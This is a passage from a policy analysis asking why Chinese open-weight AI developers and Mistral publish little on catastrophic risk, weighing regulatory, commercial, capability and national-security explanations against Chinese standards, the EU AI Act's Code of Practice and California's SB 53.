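DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and 01.AI all helped to draft the standard, and DeepSeek's safety report for R1 resembles it in several ways. The standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, along with classification models that recognise the 31 risks. R1's filter starts with a keyword list, and a second model then checks the answer. DeepSeek's own test has 20 questions per subcategory, the standard's minimum for the less political risks, and discrimination is one of its four main categories. Twenty is a round number and any safety test might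 cover discrimination, so some of this could be coincidence. Still, a company that helped write one set of content tests would naturally reuse the approach.

The scores are harder to explain as written for a regulator. The 90% pass rate applies to the model's unfiltered output. On DeepSeek's own test, only 74.8% of R1's unfiltered answers would have passed, compared with 91.5% with the filter on. R1 may still have passed its official assessment, because DeepSeek used different questions and a different grader. But a company trying to show compliance would be unlikely to publish the lower figure. The standard may explain the form of DeepSeek's tests, but *Nature*'s referees remain the better explanation for why DeepSeek published the results.

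The standard also gives developers no reason to put their results in a technical report. Providers must tell the public whom the service suits, what its limitations are, which models it uses and what personal information it collects, but they don't have to publish test scores. The standard also defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interface, so uploading weights to a download site doesn't by itself seem to trigger an assessment. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba all run services too, but the assessment covers the service rather than the release of weights.

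The regulatory explanation has a serious problem. If the standard determined what developers publish, content-safety scores should have become more common after November 2025, but Z.ai and DeepSeek apparently left them out of their 2026 reports on GLM-5 and V4. Both companies presumably still ran content tests for their services, so the regulator's interest in a subject evidently isn't enough to get the results published.

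Enforcement may also be patchy. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### What the Governance Framework says about catastrophic risk

Chinese regulators do discuss catastrophic risk, but mostly in non-binding documents. China's computer emergency response centre and TC260, the committee responsible for the safety standard, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, guided the work. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe the framework as guidance rather than regulation.

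The framework warns that AI could cause a loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It says that developers train models on broad datasets that may include the basic science of such weapons, and that some systems can also look up further material. Extremists or terrorists could then use a model "to design, manufacture, synthesize and use" these weapons (quoted in China Daily). The framework's proposed remedies include keeping sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data.

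To address loss of control over AI, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These could work for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but not for weights that others have downloaded.

According to Sheehan and Singer, the framework is also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. It warns that flaws in a base model can spread to everything built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Its only proposed remedy is for developers and others to do more to assess how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. This remedy doesn't amount to a tampering test or give developers a reason to withhold weights.

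Nothing in their account suggests that a developer must test its model for these dangers or publish the results. They expect political content to remain the regulator's main concern, as it has been in all of China's binding AI rules so far. This supports a modest version of the regulatory explanation, that Chinese law doesn't require developers to report on catastrophic risk. A bolder version, that the authorities discourage the subject, fits the evidence badly, because a Chinese company that published a biological-weapons evaluation would be addressing a danger named in its regulator's guidance.

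State-affiliated researchers at CAICT have published results on one of these dangers, cyber misuse. Their tests of 15 Chinese coding models included attempts by non-experts to obtain attack code. According to AI Safety in China, 32.7% of the attempts produced working code, and 9.5% of outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, and its report didn't discuss CBRN risks. A developer following CAICT's priorities would therefore work on cyber risks first, which is also the area where Z.ai has been most open.

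CAICT and other institutions also launched voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies in Shanghai in July 2025. ITHome reported that the commitments included guarding against frontier risks, and that CAICT planned to implement them through disclosure and testing. This also makes it unlikely that companies are silent about catastrophic risks because officials disapprove of reporting them, though the commitments could be as weak as the voluntary ones made in Seoul.

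### From guidance to binding rules

China's regulatory position is changing quickly. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, warns in its preface about AI that improves itself and raises the possibility that the speed and direction of the technology could move beyond human prediction and control. It also adds a separate framework for managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Like its predecessor, it consists of recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

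China may adopt binding rules for AI agents, as it has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that a Chinese policy from May 2026 named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and directed developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour by agents. China still has no general AI law, but its economic planning agency promised in July 2026 to speed up work on one, according to a weekly bulletin from a Chinese research centre for industrial cybersecurity.

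Chinese guidance has turned into standards before. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 drafted a plan for new standards four months after the first framework, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Developers that are waiting for a binding rule before they test for loss of control may therefore get one soon. But the new rules could work like the filing system, where only the authorities see the test results.

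### When Mistral has to assess catastrophic risk

Mistral's legal position is almost the reverse of DeepSeek's. European law requires some developers to assess catastrophic risk, but they have to publish very little of the result.

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever they are based. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure (CSET, 2025). The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

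The Act's open-source exemption from documentation duties doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. If Large 4 is above the threshold, publishing its weights doesn't excuse Mistral from any of the four duties.

Mistral hasn't made clear whether its models exceed the threshold of 10^25 training operations, but a rough estimate suggests they could. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter used on each token of text. If Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, as Z.ai's GLM-5 was, it would reach the threshold by using about 58 billion parameters per token, or roughly 6% of its total. Large models often use only a small share of their parameters at a time, so Large 4 could fall on either side. The smaller Medium 3.5 might also exceed the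 threshold. If it uses all of its 128 billion parameters for every token, about 13 trillion tokens would be enough.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, so they covered Large 3 and any later model that reached the threshold. The European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, nearly three months before Mistral published Large 4's weights.

### What a signatory writes and who reads it

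The EU's Code of Practice, which Mistral signed, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Regulators presume that a company following the Code is complying with the law. The Code's chapter on safety and security, whose text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models with systemic risk.

The process starts with a framework, very similar to a frontier safety framework, which the company must complete at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It has to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, describe the safeguards each level would require, and estimate when the company's models will reach the next level.

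Next, the company must assess the model for at least four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Its tests must draw out as much capability as a realistic attacker could, for example through fine-tuning, and check whether safeguards withstand that kind of attack. For open weights, this comes close to requiring a tampering test. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. The company may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

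The company then writes a Model Report, which must explain why the risks are acceptable and include all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks. It must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the regulator can judge the results for itself.

| Document | What the AI Office, the EU's regulator, receives | What the company must publish |
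|---|---|---|
| Framework | The full text, within five business days of its completion | A summary, if necessary |
| Model Report | The full text by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if it gets an interim report | A summary of the results and safeguards, if necessary |
| Detailed records of tests and safeguards, kept for at least ten years | Copies on request | Nothing |
| Reports of serious incidents | A first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing |

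A signatory has to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it can remove sensitive commercial information. A Model Report written to this standard could easily reach level 3 if anyone outside the AI Office could read it. CSET criticises the chapter for this limit on publication, because it greatly reduces public scrutiny of what companies do.

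A further exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already on the market. The company has to show that its model scores no higher than the older model on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and creates no materially new danger. It also needs detailed knowledge of the older model, which must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment.

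This is a stricter version of the marginal-risk argument that open developers often make. Mistral couldn't just point to MiMo-V2.6-Pro's higher cyber scores, because that model is too recent to serve as the comparison unless Xiaomi has completed the assessment and sent its report to the AI Office. Mistral would also struggle to qualify Large 4 by comparing it with a model from before July 2025, because it advertises Large 4's cyber skills so strongly. So if Large 4 poses systemic risk, Mistral would probably have to rely on the words "if necessary" to justify publishing no summary.

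### What a thin public record can hide

Mistral's public documents would look the same whether it had assessed Large 4's catastrophic risks in detail or not at all. If Large 4 is above the threshold and Mistral is keeping its promises under the Code, the AI Office has a report on the model's CBRN and loss-of-control risks, including test results that the public documents don't mention. Mistral might also have a complete safety framework that it has never published. If Large 4 is below the threshold, Mistral may have done none of this work.

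Public documents may understate how much testing a developer did, because in both Europe and China a developer can satisfy its regulator without telling the public much. Z.ai's report on GLM-5, for example, contains no safety section, but the company may have given the authorities the results of thousands of content tests.

The regulators' files probably differ much more than the public documents. A complete European file would cover biological weapons, while a complete Chinese one would cover subversion and defamation. Mistral and Z.ai could therefore publish similar documents even if Chinese rules had led Z.ai to test for the wrong things. The comparison is good evidence of how regulation affects publication, but much weaker evidence of how it affects testing.

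The comparison does, however, give reason to doubt that Chinese reports would cover catastrophic risk if the CAC started checking for it. Europe already has a regulator with that job, and Mistral, the leading European developer of open weights, still publishes almost nothing on the subject. The EU has mostly required developers to test for these risks without requiring them to publish the results.

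### California's duty to publish

California requires developers to publish more. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model above the compute threshold, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to be close to California's law.

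Neither law is limited to American companies, but their compute threshold, ten times the European one, probably excludes most of the open-weight models in this comparison. A trillion-parameter model trained on as many tokens as GLM-5 would reach it only if it used about 585 billion of those parameters per token. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, so its obligations depend on whether it has trained a model above the compute threshold. Revenue could be a second reason why the main duties don't apply to Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot.

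These laws don't explain the better reporting by American developers very well, because the dates and thresholds don't fit. OpenAI published its tampering tests for gpt-oss in August 2025, before SB 53 became law. Reflection AI and Thinking Machines are start-ups that had only just released their first models, so they are unlikely to have had $500 million in revenue the year before. Google passes the revenue test, but the largest Gemma 4 model is so small that it would need more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach the compute threshold. Google published no catastrophic-risk results for Gemma, and under these thresholds SB 53 didn't require any.

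### What Chinese reports include and what they leave out

The regulatory explanation combines two claims. The first is that content rules explain what Chinese safety reports include. This is plausible for DeepSeek, whose tests resemble those in the standard it helped to write. It is less convincing for Z.ai's GLM-4.5, which was tested on SafetyBench, because SafetyBench is multiple-choice and the standard's tests use text the model writes. The claim also explains little about reports with no safety results at all.

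The second claim, which is the one observers usually mean, is that the same rules explain why catastrophic risk is missing. The baseline weakens this claim considerably. Mistral has no duty to test its models for subversive content before offering them in Europe, and it may have a legal duty to assess CBRN risks, yet its public documents leave out much the same things as DeepSeek's. Google did the same with Gemma 4. Chinese content rules can't explain either case, so at least one other cause must be enough to produce the omission on its own, and it could also operate in China.

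The second claim could still be true of some Chinese companies. Content testing takes staff time, and a small team that has to update thousands of questions every month may have nobody left to study pathogens. Mistral and Moonshot could leave out catastrophic risks for different reasons. A technical report that omits these risks doesn't show why, so the claim needs evidence from inside the Chinese companies, for instance from employees who wanted to test for catastrophic risks but had to work on the filing instead.

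China's planned agent standard could provide a better test if it requires developers to check for loss of control. If Chinese technical reports then begin to cover the subject while Mistral's and Google's do not, that would be good evidence that Chinese developers write about what their regulator checks. If the Chinese reports still omit it after the standard takes effect, as GLM-5's did with content safety, the regulatory explanation will have failed on the subject where it should work best.

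## What the comparison implies for the commercial and national-security explanations

Commercial incentives could explain why Mistral and the Chinese developers both report so little about catastrophic risk, since they compete for many of the same customers. These incentives fit the cases better than regulation does, although cost, the most obvious commercial reason, fits poorly. National-security pressure may further reduce what Chinese developers report, but Mistral reports about as little without that pressure.

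The commercial explanation combines four pressures that predict different things.

| Pressure | Mistral | Smaller labs outside China | Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing costs money and time | Reports a fair amount, since it is well funded | Report least | Alibaba reports more than the start-ups |
| Buyers want performance and few refusals | Advertises skill and says little about danger | Do the same | Do the same |
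| A bad result damages the company | Publishes only flattering results | Do the same | Do the same |
| Nobody can recall published weights | Says little about its open models | Say little | Say more about closed models than open ones |

### The cost of testing

The computing for a cyber evaluation costs very little. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. One long attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI usually averaged ten attempts, which would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with V4-Pro. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

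In these tests, people cost more than computing because experts have to design the simulated networks and grade answers about biology. But SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 in both cybersecurity and biology. Reflection AI and Thinking Machines reported far more than Mistral, which had just raised €3 billion, although they should have reported least if cost were the reason for sparse reporting.

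Time is a more plausible obstacle than money. CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The Wire China reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on a closely watched coding leaderboard within a day of its launch. Another model could overtake it just as fast, so a developer that spends three weeks on tests before launching loses some of the time when its model is most competitive.

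However, Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral all sold access to their models for ten days or more before publishing the weights. They could have used that time for testing without giving up those sales. Mistral waited three weeks, which would have been almost enough time for an assessment like CAISI's.

### What buyers ask for

Some buyers clearly want fewer refusals. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach involving OpenAI's models because the guardrails on American models had blocked its requests. After GLM-5.3 came out, a user on Hugging Face complained that it refused more than GLM-5.2, and GrizzlyBear5678 made much the same complaint in *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*. These are anecdotes, but Mistral evidently sees the same demand, since it promotes Large 4 for refusing less security work.

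This demand explains weak refusals better than it explains missing tests. A customer who dislikes refusals loses nothing if the developer measures what the model knows about pathogens and publishes the score. More fundamentally, the buyer doesn't bear most of the risk. A bank cares whether a model leaks its data or goes offline. It gains very little from knowing whether a stranger could use the same weights to grow a virus, so it has little reason to pay for that information.

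Mistral's platform shows what a seller of open models thinks customers will pay for. *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (Mistral AI, 11 August 2026) announces that the company will host other developers' open models alongside its own, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Mistral offers customers a choice of where their data is processed, guaranteed service levels and freedom to switch models. The announcement quotes five executives from customers and partners, who mention data residency, reliability and control over infrastructure. Neither they nor Mistral mentions safety testing.

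Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* names GLM 5.3 as the first of these models, but Z.ai didn't announce GLM-5.3 until three days after Mistral's post. Mistral says it deprecated GLM-5.2 in favour of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Mistral AI's documentation page for the older model, *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026), lists how much text the model can read and write and notes that Mistral serves it unmodified, but has no safety information.

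Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, also gives customers little information about catastrophic risk. It has no refusal rates, no results on biological or chemical weapons and no section on safeguards. It refers readers to the technical report for GLM-5, whose main text contains no safety evaluation. A European company choosing between Large 4 and GLM-5.3 therefore has no CBRN results from either developer.

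The market also extends well beyond Mistral. Microsoft offers GLM 5.3 through the Azure catalogue as *FW GLM 5.3*, on servers run by the American company Fireworks.

The developers' shared market is fairly consistent with their sparse reporting on catastrophic risk, but buyer demand can't be the whole explanation. Buyers have a reason to care about agent hijacking, and GLM-5.2 resisted it well. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried succeeded, and the model withstood more automated attacks than the other open-weight models. Yet CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on agent security. Z.ai either left out or never obtained a safety result that would have helped it sell the model, which looks more like habit than commercial calculation.

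### The risk of publishing a bad result

Z.ai's candour about GLM-5.3 gave a competitor evidence to use against it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI linked to the model's launch page when he warned about open-weight models. A company that expects its disclosures to be used this way has a reason to keep its worst results private.

But reporting no cyber or safeguard results for GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, didn't protect the model, because outsiders' findings became the public record. Z.ai later published a CyberGym score of 77.2% for GLM-5.2, but only as a baseline to show how much GLM-5.3 had improved.

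OpenAI and Reflection AI published their results alongside other models' scores, which makes high scores look less alarming. Beam ranked first on the test about dangerous pathogens, for example, but four other models scored within a point of it. Mistral could have presented biology results for Large 4 in the same way, so fear of a bad headline is a weak reason for publishing none.

Reputation and demand together explain which capabilities developers write about. Cyber skill has legitimate buyers, because defenders also need to find flaws. Detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens has far fewer buyers and attracts worse publicity. On this account, developers would be expected to advertise cyber results and omit biology, as Mistral did with Large 4 and Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

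The GLM-5.3 card reports results on three cyber tests. In one of them, ExploitGym, a model has to build working attacks. GLM-5.3 solved 130 of the 869 tasks with a limit of six hours per task, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai writes that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected", but lists this among the model's strengths, directly below coding. If skill at building attacks can grow faster than the developer expects, knowledge useful for biological weapons might too, and the card gives no sign that Z.ai checked for this.

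The card also makes it harder to put GLM-5.3 at level 2. The card alone would be at level 0, with the cyber scores recorded separately, because it contains neither refusal scores nor a discussion of risk. The case for level 2 now depends on Z.ai's launch announcement, in which the company connected the model's cyber skill to the delay.

### Weights that nobody can recall

An open-weight developer can't rely on the kind of safeguards that let Meta release the first Muse Spark. Axios reports that Z.ai has conceded it can't control how people use GLM-5.3 once the weights are public. If a developer's tests find a serious danger, it must therefore either withhold the weights or publish them along with evidence that it knew of the danger, a choice it can avoid by not testing.

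This pressure could explain why Google says so much less about Gemma than about Gemini. It also fits the reports that open-weight developers do publish, since OpenAI, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines all reached reassuring conclusions. No developer in this comparison has released an open model after reporting that it crossed a threshold. Developers may not publish bad results, or they may withhold the models that produce them, which is how testing should work.

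This explanation fits Alibaba less well. Its flagship Qwen 3.5 Max is closed, so Alibaba could add safeguards or withdraw it, but the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability results for that model either. Alibaba must have some other reason for reporting so little.

### Were the models too weak to need testing?

Mistral and the Chinese developers may have left out catastrophic risk because their models were too far behind the leading models to pose any. That would explain the omission without a commercial motive.

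The research group Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. AISI estimated the gap in cyber skills in July, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an estimate from October, based on GLM-5.3.

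| Source | Period or date | Ability | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The estimates don't show a steady trend. The general gap widened slightly, while the cyber gap narrowed in AISI's tests and then looked wider in Epoch AI's, which use a different method. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the true lag would be nearly eight months.

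Even an eight-month lag is a poor excuse now, because the leading models have become dangerous enough for their developers to restrict them. OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry by August 2025. An open model eight months behind would have had similar general ability by about April 2026, before either GLM-5.3 or Large 4 was released. As Beam showed, general ability is a poor guide to biological skill, which is a reason to test for that skill directly.

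Trailing the leading models was a much better excuse for sparse reporting in 2024, when those models were far weaker. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in November 2024 scored 129 on Epoch AI's index, while Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026. An open developer could trail by as many months as it did in 2024 and still have a far more capable model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 141 on the same index, and OpenAI thought that was enough to justify an expensive study. GLM-5 scored 147 six months later, but Z.ai published no such study. Although the margins of error overlap a little, it is hard to argue that gpt-oss needed testing and GLM-5 didn't.

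The capability explanation also doesn't fit the pattern across developers. If it were right, the leading Chinese developers would report more than Mistral, whose models have mostly been weaker than the best Chinese ones. Z.ai does report slightly more than Mistral, but DeepSeek apparently published no safety results for V4, even though it judged the model to be only months behind the leading ones.

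Open models still have limits. On AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled. AISI also warns that its results cover only cyber and that open models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. A developer that believes its model is too weak to be dangerous could publish results like these as evidence. Weakness is therefore a reason to expect short, reassuring risk sections, but most of these documents have no risk section at all.

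### Why a Chinese developer might fear the record

The national-security explanation is that Chinese developers avoid reporting catastrophic risks because both the American and Chinese governments could use the reports against them. If DeepSeek reported that one of its models could help a novice produce a pathogen, American officials could quote the report to justify banning the model from government systems or keeping it off American cloud platforms. Chinese officials might decide that DeepSeek should no longer publish such weights.

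The foreign part of this fear is reasonable. CNAS lists offensive cyber operations and biological weapons among the dangers of Chinese AI, and argues that the Chinese Communist Party treats these systems as instruments of great-power competition. It wants the US Commerce Department to publish a national-security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. CNAS doesn't claim that this fear is why Chinese developers say little about risks, but its report shows how an American reader might use a detailed risk section.

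The domestic half is more speculative. The Wire China reports that Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to encourage open source, but also warned about how fast AI was advancing. It suggests that limits on open weights may now be necessary. Meinhardt and colleagues note that state support for open models has mattered a great deal and is not guaranteed to last. A start-up whose business depends on open releases might well not want to document dangers that could lead the state to restrict them.

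However, a company that doesn't report risks hides less when its model is open, because outsiders can run it themselves. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers without Z.ai's help. CNAS likewise wants the government to test models. A company's own admission could still do it more damage than a rival government's test, since nobody could dismiss the admission as biased.

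Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 is also evidence against the explanation, at least for cyber. Western companies kept selling Z.ai's models after it publicly cited the danger of misuse. Mistral chose GLM-5.3 to replace GLM-5.2, and Microsoft added it to the Azure catalogue. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering rules for open models, but attributed this to the models' growing capabilities in general.

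American companies also face government pressure over dangerous capabilities. The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly over cyber concerns in both cases, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI still announced that the new model was better at biology and cyber tasks. So a company can document a danger even when its government may act on the information. But OpenAI can negotiate with Washington in a way DeepSeek can't, and it didn't plan to publish the model's weights.

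### What Mistral's silence can and cannot rule out

A government might treat a risk section from DeepSeek as proof that a rival power is building weapons, but is unlikely to treat one from Mistral that way. Mistral presents itself as Europe's alternative to American and Chinese AI, and it invited state authorities to test Large 4 before publishing the weights. It still published no biology results, so a developer can be silent about them even without this kind of pressure.

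The comparison with Mistral shows only that commercial reasons may be enough to explain sparse reporting on catastrophic risk. It doesn't show that government pressure has no effect in China. If buyers don't ask about catastrophic risk and the government might react badly to what a developer reports, a Chinese developer has two reasons to leave it out, and either could be enough.

Any effect of national-security pressure would be easier to see if developers had a commercial reason to report. Suppose large customers began to demand biology results and Mistral started publishing them. If Chinese developers did the same, national-security pressure probably had little effect. If they published nothing and lost sales, something other than commercial incentives would have to be holding them back.

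### Observations that would separate the explanations

| Observation | Expected if commercial incentives dominate | Expected if national-security pressure dominates | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable labs outside China begin to report | Chinese labs follow within a few releases | Chinese labs stay silent | Too early to tell |
| A Chinese lab's model gains strong cyber skills | The lab advertises them and omits biology | The lab omits both | Z.ai advertised cyber and omitted biology |
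| A platform requires risk results from the models it hosts | Chinese labs supply them | Chinese labs refuse, or supply them only in private | No known requirement |
| A government penalises a Chinese lab for a danger it documented | Other Chinese labs keep advertising cyber skill | Other Chinese labs remove their cyber scores | No known case |

Thinking Machines and Reflection AI began reporting on catastrophic risk only in July 2026. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 without biology results about six weeks after Inkling, too soon for the omission to count as a refusal to follow. The next flagship models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot will be more informative. But American labs may have their own reasons to report, so a change at Mistral or LG would be a better test.

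The way Z.ai advertised cyber skill is the most useful evidence available now, and it favours the commercial explanation. A defender of the national-security explanation could reply that biology is more sensitive, because an admission about biological weapons would cause a worse scandal than one about software flaws. That may be true, but Mistral made the same choice without the same exposure, so the reply adds an assumption to explain what commercial incentives already explain.

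Mistral could run the platform test itself. It hosts Z.ai's model on terms it sets, so it could require CBRN test results as a condition. Z.ai's answer would be informative even if Mistral never published the results. A company willing to share them with a European partner but not with the public probably already has them and is worried about who else would read them. But it would be awkward for Mistral to ask while it publishes no such results for Large 4.
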